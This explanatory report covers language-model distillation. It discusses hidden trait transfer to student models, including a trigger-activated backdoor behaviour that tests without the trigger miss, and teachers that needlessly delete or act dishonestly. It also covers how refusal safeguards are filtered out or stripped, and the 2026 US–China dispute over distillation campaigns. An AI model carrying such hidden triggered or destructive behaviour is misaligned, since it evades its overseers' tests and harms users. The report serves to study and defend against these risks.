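Reading the training data is a poor way to detect these traits. Dang and colleagues had a language model audit the plans that passed their filter. In a trial, the model correctly flagged five obviously destructive examples, but it found only one suspicious plan among 1,200 real ones. Removing that plan didn't reduce the transfer. Methods that examine a dataset as a whole may do better, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites several that look for subliminal signals this way.

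Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks. For the teacher, this means checking what it does when a destructive or dishonest option is available but unnecessary, even if the planned training tasks never offer one. Rare habits take many runs to detect. If a teacher deletes something needlessly in 1% of such tasks, the chance of missing the habit is 37% with 100 runs and 5% with 300.

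A teacher may pass on unwanted traits even if tests find none. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French only when the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number sequences did the same on 23.5% of such prompts and never on the others, so a test without the trigger would have found nothing wrong with either model. In a similar experiment by Dang and colleagues, a triggered deletion habit didn't pass to the student, though their teacher had learned it less thoroughly than Dubiński's had. Tang, Anand and Paulo found that teachers with similar preferences can pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the teachers' own training documents expressed the preference. They advise examining those documents too, which most buyers of a closed model can't do. Tests should also cover related traits, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*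 (2026) found systematic transfer among them.

The student therefore needs its own tests. The most informative comparison is with a student trained on another teacher's answers to the same tasks, because distillation can change behaviour whatever the teacher's values are. Each version needs several training runs. A developer who had trained only Dang and colleagues' second student would have seen destruction in 8.8% of tasks and might have underestimated how serious the problem could be.

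Changing the training method can reduce transfer, but the evidence conflicts. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty that keeps the student close to its original self early in training:

L = L_SFT + λ(t) · KL(p_original ‖ p_student)

The weight λ(t) is 1 for the first third of training and then falls steadily to 0. Among students learning maths from a teacher with a favourite animal, the probability of naming that animal rose by an average of 0.9 points, down from 3.3. The gain in maths accuracy was almost the same, at 22.2 points compared with 23.0, though a Llama student's gain shrank by 7.3 points.

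Yet Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that hidden traits often transfer more strongly when training restricts how much a model can change, and typically did not transfer when all parameters could change freely. They suspect that the most harmful amount of restriction depends on the task, so both findings may be right. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, restrain the student only along one trait's direction, which cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%. This defence requires the developer to know which trait to look for.

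A developer who finds a problem in a teacher can replace its data. When Tang and Yen replaced the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original model's, the students avoided harm more often and were about as accurate on the science questions.

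## How does dependence on proprietary models shape what students learn?

A developer who trains a student model on a closed model's output gets only the text the provider returns, under the provider's rules, and only while the provider keeps the model running. This affects which training methods the developer can use and what data the student can learn from. Training on closed models' output also became a political issue in 2026, when American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of using it to build rival models.

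### What a closed teacher withholds

Many closed models reason at length before they act, but their interfaces return only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a report from September 2026, OpenAI explains that this reasoning can reveal information missing from the final answer and help others reproduce the model's abilities. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to hide the kind of text that taught DeepSeek-R1's students so much. Each thing a provider withholds rules out different methods:

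| Withheld | What the developer can't do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Fine-tune the student on the teacher's full reasoning | Train on actions, or on summaries where the provider offers them |
| Token probabilities | Use ordinary OPD, or check how many likely tokens teacher and student share | Ask the teacher for whole actions, as DAgger does |
| Parameters | Retrain the teacher to suit its student | Change the teacher's prompt |
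| A stable version | Query the same teacher again in a later experiment | Save the runs and train on them later |

When a proprietary teacher doesn't report probabilities, DAgger can still get a noisier version of the forward KL signal from the teacher's text alone. Reverse KL has no such substitute because it needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, and an interface that reports them only for the teacher's own output doesn't provide these.

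### Gaps in the reference set

A provider's safeguards also filter the training tasks. Suppose a developer has 1,000 software maintenance tasks, and 200 of them require code that demonstrates a security flaw. If the provider blocks 90% of those 200 and the teacher succeeds equally often on all the remaining tasks, the security tasks' share of the training set falls from 20% to about 2.4%. An outcome filter doesn't distinguish refusals from other failures, so the developer may mistake a blocked task for one the teacher can't solve.

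A research group's location can also limit which teacher models it can use. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic says it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Two groups with the same tasks and student model may therefore have to use different teachers.

The actions that do reach the reference set come without the reasoning behind them. In the library repair, the record might show the agent opening one file out of hundreds and adding a wrapper. Without seeing how the failed test led the agent to that file, the student may learn to open files with similar names.

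Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, measured what a student loses without the reasoning. Their teacher was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, so they could train students on its runs both with and without the reasoning. These are the students' success rates on customer-service tasks for an online shop, from τ-Bench:

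| Student | Actions only | With reasoning | Actions only, then reinforcement learning | With reasoning, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 15.2% | – | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.2% | 12.4% | 17.6% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.8% | 16.5% | 23.5% | 29.1% |

The Llama student, which never succeeded before training, learned almost nothing from actions alone. For the Qwen students, fine-tuning on the reasoning made little consistent difference by itself, but it added nearly 6 points after reinforcement learning. On a second, trip-planning benchmark, it added only 1 to 3 points.

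A provider may also deliberately give a developer worse text. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, advises providers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. Anthropic is developing safeguards with a similar purpose and wants them to leave legitimate customers unaffected. If a provider wrongly suspected a researcher, though, the researcher would unknowingly collect altered demonstrations. An outcome filter would remove demonstrations that failed, but not those that passed with slightly worse steps.

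### When the teacher disappears

Once a provider withdraws a model, other researchers can repeat only part of an experiment that used it. If the original researchers published the trajectories, anyone can train the student again. But nobody can collect runs on new tasks, try another prompt, measure the teacher's score in a different harness, or train a new student with DAgger or SCoRe. A provider may also change the safeguards around a model without changing its name, so the same request can produce different data.

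Replacing the teacher with a newer model doesn't solve the problem, because a method's benefit can depend on the teacher. For example, P2T's lead over ordinary filtering was much smaller with GLM-5 as the teacher than with Qwen. A researcher who switched teachers and found a smaller gain couldn't tell whether the original result was wrong or the method worked less well with the new teacher.

Benchmarks can also depend on closed models. In τ-Bench, GPT-4o normally plays the customer, but Penaloza and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to save compute. Later researchers can keep using that model, though scores obtained with it aren't directly comparable with those from the original benchmark.

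### Hints in place of reasoning

Penaloza and colleagues proposed π-Distill in February 2026 for teachers that show only their actions. The student doesn't copy these actions. They go into a model's prompt as a hint, and the model writes its own reasoning:

1. The developer collects the strong model's successful runs and turns the shortest one for each task into a hint.
2. A teacher copy of the small model sees the task and the hint, while a student copy sees only the task. The two copies share all their parameters.
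3. The teacher copy attempts the task and receives a reward.
4. Training updates the shared parameters, so what the model learns with the hint can help it without the hint.

In the library repair, the hint might list four commands: run the tests, open the file, add the wrapper and run the tests again. The teacher copy would still have to work out why each command makes sense.

The method is a form of training with privileged information. Let T(o) be the probability that the teacher copy writes the run o, S(o) the probability that the student copy does, and R(o) the reward. The two objectives are:

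J_teacher = E_{o∼T}[ R(o) ] − β KL(T ‖ S), with S held fixed

J_student = E_{o∼T}[ (S(o)/T(o)) · R(o) ] − β KL(T ‖ S), with T held fixed

Training maximises a mixture of them:

J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student

The teacher's objective rewards success but penalises runs the student would be unlikely to write. With β = 0.1, a run with probability 0.5 under the teacher copy and 0.005 under the student copy loses 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, from a maximum reward of 1. If the student's probability were 0.25, the run would lose only 0.07. The teacher copy therefore learns to use the hint in ways the student can follow.

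The ratio S(o)/T(o) in the student's objective corrects for sampling the runs from the teacher copy. Averaging over those runs gives Σ T(o) · (S(o)/T(o)) · R(o) = Σ S(o) R(o), which is the student's own expected reward as long as the teacher copy can generate every run that the student can. The KL term adds ordinary imitation of the teacher copy. Setting α to 0 optimizes only the student's objective, 1 optimizes only the teacher's, and 0.5 weights them equally.

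Penaloza and colleagues tried three kinds of hint: the full tool calls, the names of the tools alone, and a summary written by the small model. They trained on 500 shop tasks, with hints for 300 of them, and on 45 trip-planning tasks, all with hints. The tests used 115 other shop tasks and 180 other trips. They compared π-Distill with the usual procedure, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning. They also tested on-policy self-distillation with the same hints and rewards. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs:

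| Training | Trips, 4 billion | Shop, 4 billion | Trips, 8 billion | Shop, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 5.0 | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.1 | 15.2 | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| SFT on actions, then reinforcement learning | 23.3 | 17.6 | 31.3 | 23.5 |
| SFT on full reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 26.4 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 29.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 29.8 | 23.1 | 37.5 | 27.3 |
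| π-Distill, α = 0 | 28.5 | 25.3 | 40.7 | 31.1 |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | 33.8 | 22.6 | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| π-Distill, α = 1 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 44.1 | 29.7 |

Penaloza and colleagues called training with full reasoning a "soft" upper bound for methods that use only actions. With the larger student, every version of π-Distill exceeded this bound, by 8 to 12 points on the trip benchmark and by up to 2 on the shop benchmark. The trip gain is convincing, but the shop gain is within the variation between training runs. The best version almost matched DeepSeek's 45.0% on the trip benchmark but was far below its 51.3% on the shop benchmark.

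The results on unfamiliar tasks are less clear. On 50 airline tasks, the paper reports that self-distillation beat training with full reasoning by up to 6 points. π-Distill's best score was 12%, compared with 8% for training with full reasoning, a difference of two tasks. On seven sets of search questions, π-Distill with α at 0 or 0.5 beat training with full reasoning for the larger student, but full reasoning worked best for the smaller one. The strong model's reasoning may matter more when the student is less able to produce its own.

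In general, the more a hint changed the model's behaviour before training, the lower the final score. Equal weights were the most reliable. With α at 0, hints that the untrained model couldn't use gave poor results, and with α at 1, the teacher copy sometimes learned to ignore the hint.

π-Distill used at most one teacher run per task, compared with 15,885 runs for fine-tuning on the shop tasks, so it could save money with an expensive teacher. But it needs tasks with a reward, and a student capable of using the hints. The Llama model failed every task even with them, so Penaloza and colleagues had to train it on full reasoning first. They also used an open model in place of a closed one, and a closed model's actions could be harder to explain. Claude Opus 4.6's short runs on Terminal-Lego, in which it often edited files without looking at them, might make poor hints.

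### Open-weight teachers

An open-weight teacher avoids most of these problems. The developer can see its reasoning, calculate its probabilities for any text and keep an exact copy indefinitely. On Terminal-Lego, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 also taught students better than Claude Opus 4.6 did, so choosing an open model does not necessarily produce a worse student.

The main drawback of open models as teachers is on tasks that only the strongest models can solve. According to CyberScoop, the Chinese company Moonshot AI acknowledged in July 2026 that its open model Kimi K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Very large open models are also expensive to run, though developers can rent access to them. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the American security think tank CNAS, notes that the large American cloud companies host models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

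Future open models may come with more restrictions. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported in November that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also cited reports that China has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A saved copy of an existing model would still work, but a developer who expected a better open teacher every few months might not get one.

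Researchers can't tell from a teacher's open weights where its abilities came from. An open model may have learned from a closed one, in which case its students could inherit the closed model's habits indirectly.

### The 2026 dispute

For years, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have barred customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. It isn't always clear what counts as competing. A small model that chooses repair routines for a planning system hardly competes with ChatGPT, but a general programming agent trained on Claude's runs might compete with Claude. Providers permit some distillation. CNAS notes, for example, that OpenAI offers business customers tools for training custom versions of its models.

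On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of breaking its terms through over 16 million exchanges with Claude, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Many requests concerned programming, tool use and reasoning, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence" based on account and network records, which outsiders can't inspect. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of 28.8 million interactions through 25,000 accounts in six weeks.

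In July, the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's technology to build Kimi K3. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently. Moonshot didn't answer CyberScoop's request for comment before publication. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that some researchers outside the company also objected, citing a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

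In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI go further than Anthropic did. They name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describe distillation as the "core" of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about it.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after that period and long after R1's release in early 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released openly. These problems make it hard to rely on the advisory for which model learned from which, though they don't refute the accusation.

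On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July and saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign. It blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but wasn't sure that all of it was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot.

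### How much of a student's ability does the copied text explain?

Even if every accusation is true, the Chinese models may not owe most of their ability to American ones. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens. The research group Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS concludes that even a third of the extracted text would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude".

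That overstates the difference. A third of Lambert's estimate is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times R1's data. The three companies' shares were also unequal. DeepSeek made less than 1% of the exchanges, so if they were of average length, it collected about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than Epoch AI's figure for R1. MiniMax's share was well over 100 billion tokens. These totals don't show how much of the text the companies kept for training, or how much it helped. On the other hand, they cover only campaigns that Anthropic detected and disclosed.

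Distillation can have a large effect, as it did on DeepSeek's student models. But reinforcement learning without a teacher also greatly improved DeepSeek's much larger model, so a strong score isn't enough to tell which method produced it.

CNAS acknowledges that the effect on the accused companies' models is hard to measure. The direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the copied text, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and maths than on abstract puzzles, but this might be because programming and maths are easier to copy, or because Chinese companies spent their limited compute on the most commercially valuable skills.

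CNAS still thinks the benefit is substantial, partly because well-funded companies wouldn't go to such trouble if the copied text didn't help. It also cites a Fudan University researcher who urged Chinese AI companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is reasonable evidence that the text helps, but we can't tell from it whether the text accounts for a small part of a model's ability or most of it. The claim that copying is the core of these companies' strategy therefore goes beyond the public evidence.

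### Safeguards, investment and open research

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation probably won't keep the original's safeguards. This can happen because a developer who wants a capable student collects solved tasks, and an outcome filter removes the runs in which the teacher refused. The student's training data then contains few refusals. Some of a provider's safeguards also work outside the model, such as account monitoring, and training text can't transfer those.

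The same thing happens in authorised distillation, so the student's developer has to add safeguards whatever the source of the data. Open release creates a further problem. The House report says that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. This would be true even if Zhipu had never used an American model.

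The argument about investment depends more directly on copying. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, estimated in an interview for *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) that foreign companies can stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost. That is only an interview estimate, but distillation clearly can save money, since DeepSeek's fine-tuning data cost about a twentieth as much as the run that first produced R1's long reasoning. If rivals can copy such results soon after release, companies have less reason to pay for the original research.

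Stricter rules would also have drawbacks. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" and says leading companies routinely distil their own models. Much of the academic research on agents has relied on closed teachers, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 2026. Cheap open models give customers an alternative to the large providers, and the House report found that American businesses were adopting Chinese ones because they are inexpensive, adaptable and competitive in performance. A ban on training competitors protects a provider's investment but also shields it from competition.

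The American companies' position on consent is also open to challenge. Johnson notes that they face lawsuits from media organisations, artists and others who say the companies trained on their work without permission or payment. The cases differ because a model's output, unlike a published article, comes from a service with terms of use. But someone who thinks it is fair to train on public text without permission needs a reason other than lack of consent, such as breach of contract or fraud, to object to training on a model's answers.

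### Proposed laws

The most advanced proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the government would have to assess foreign extraction attacks on closed American models and publish a list of those responsible, and could then impose sanctions and trade restrictions on them. The bill's sponsors introduced it on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would require $35 million in spending through 2031, if Congress provides the money. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the federal government to pass it.

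Some supporters want Congress to narrow the bill. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on violations of terms of service. Providers write those terms, so the definition could let them influence which uses the government treats as attacks.

Two other bills focus on defence. One, described in *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* from Representative George Whitesides' office, would make it easier for AI companies to share information about attacks. Harrigan and Whitesides announced the other, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October 2026. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According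 to Johnson, NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing between open models that has helped drive innovation.
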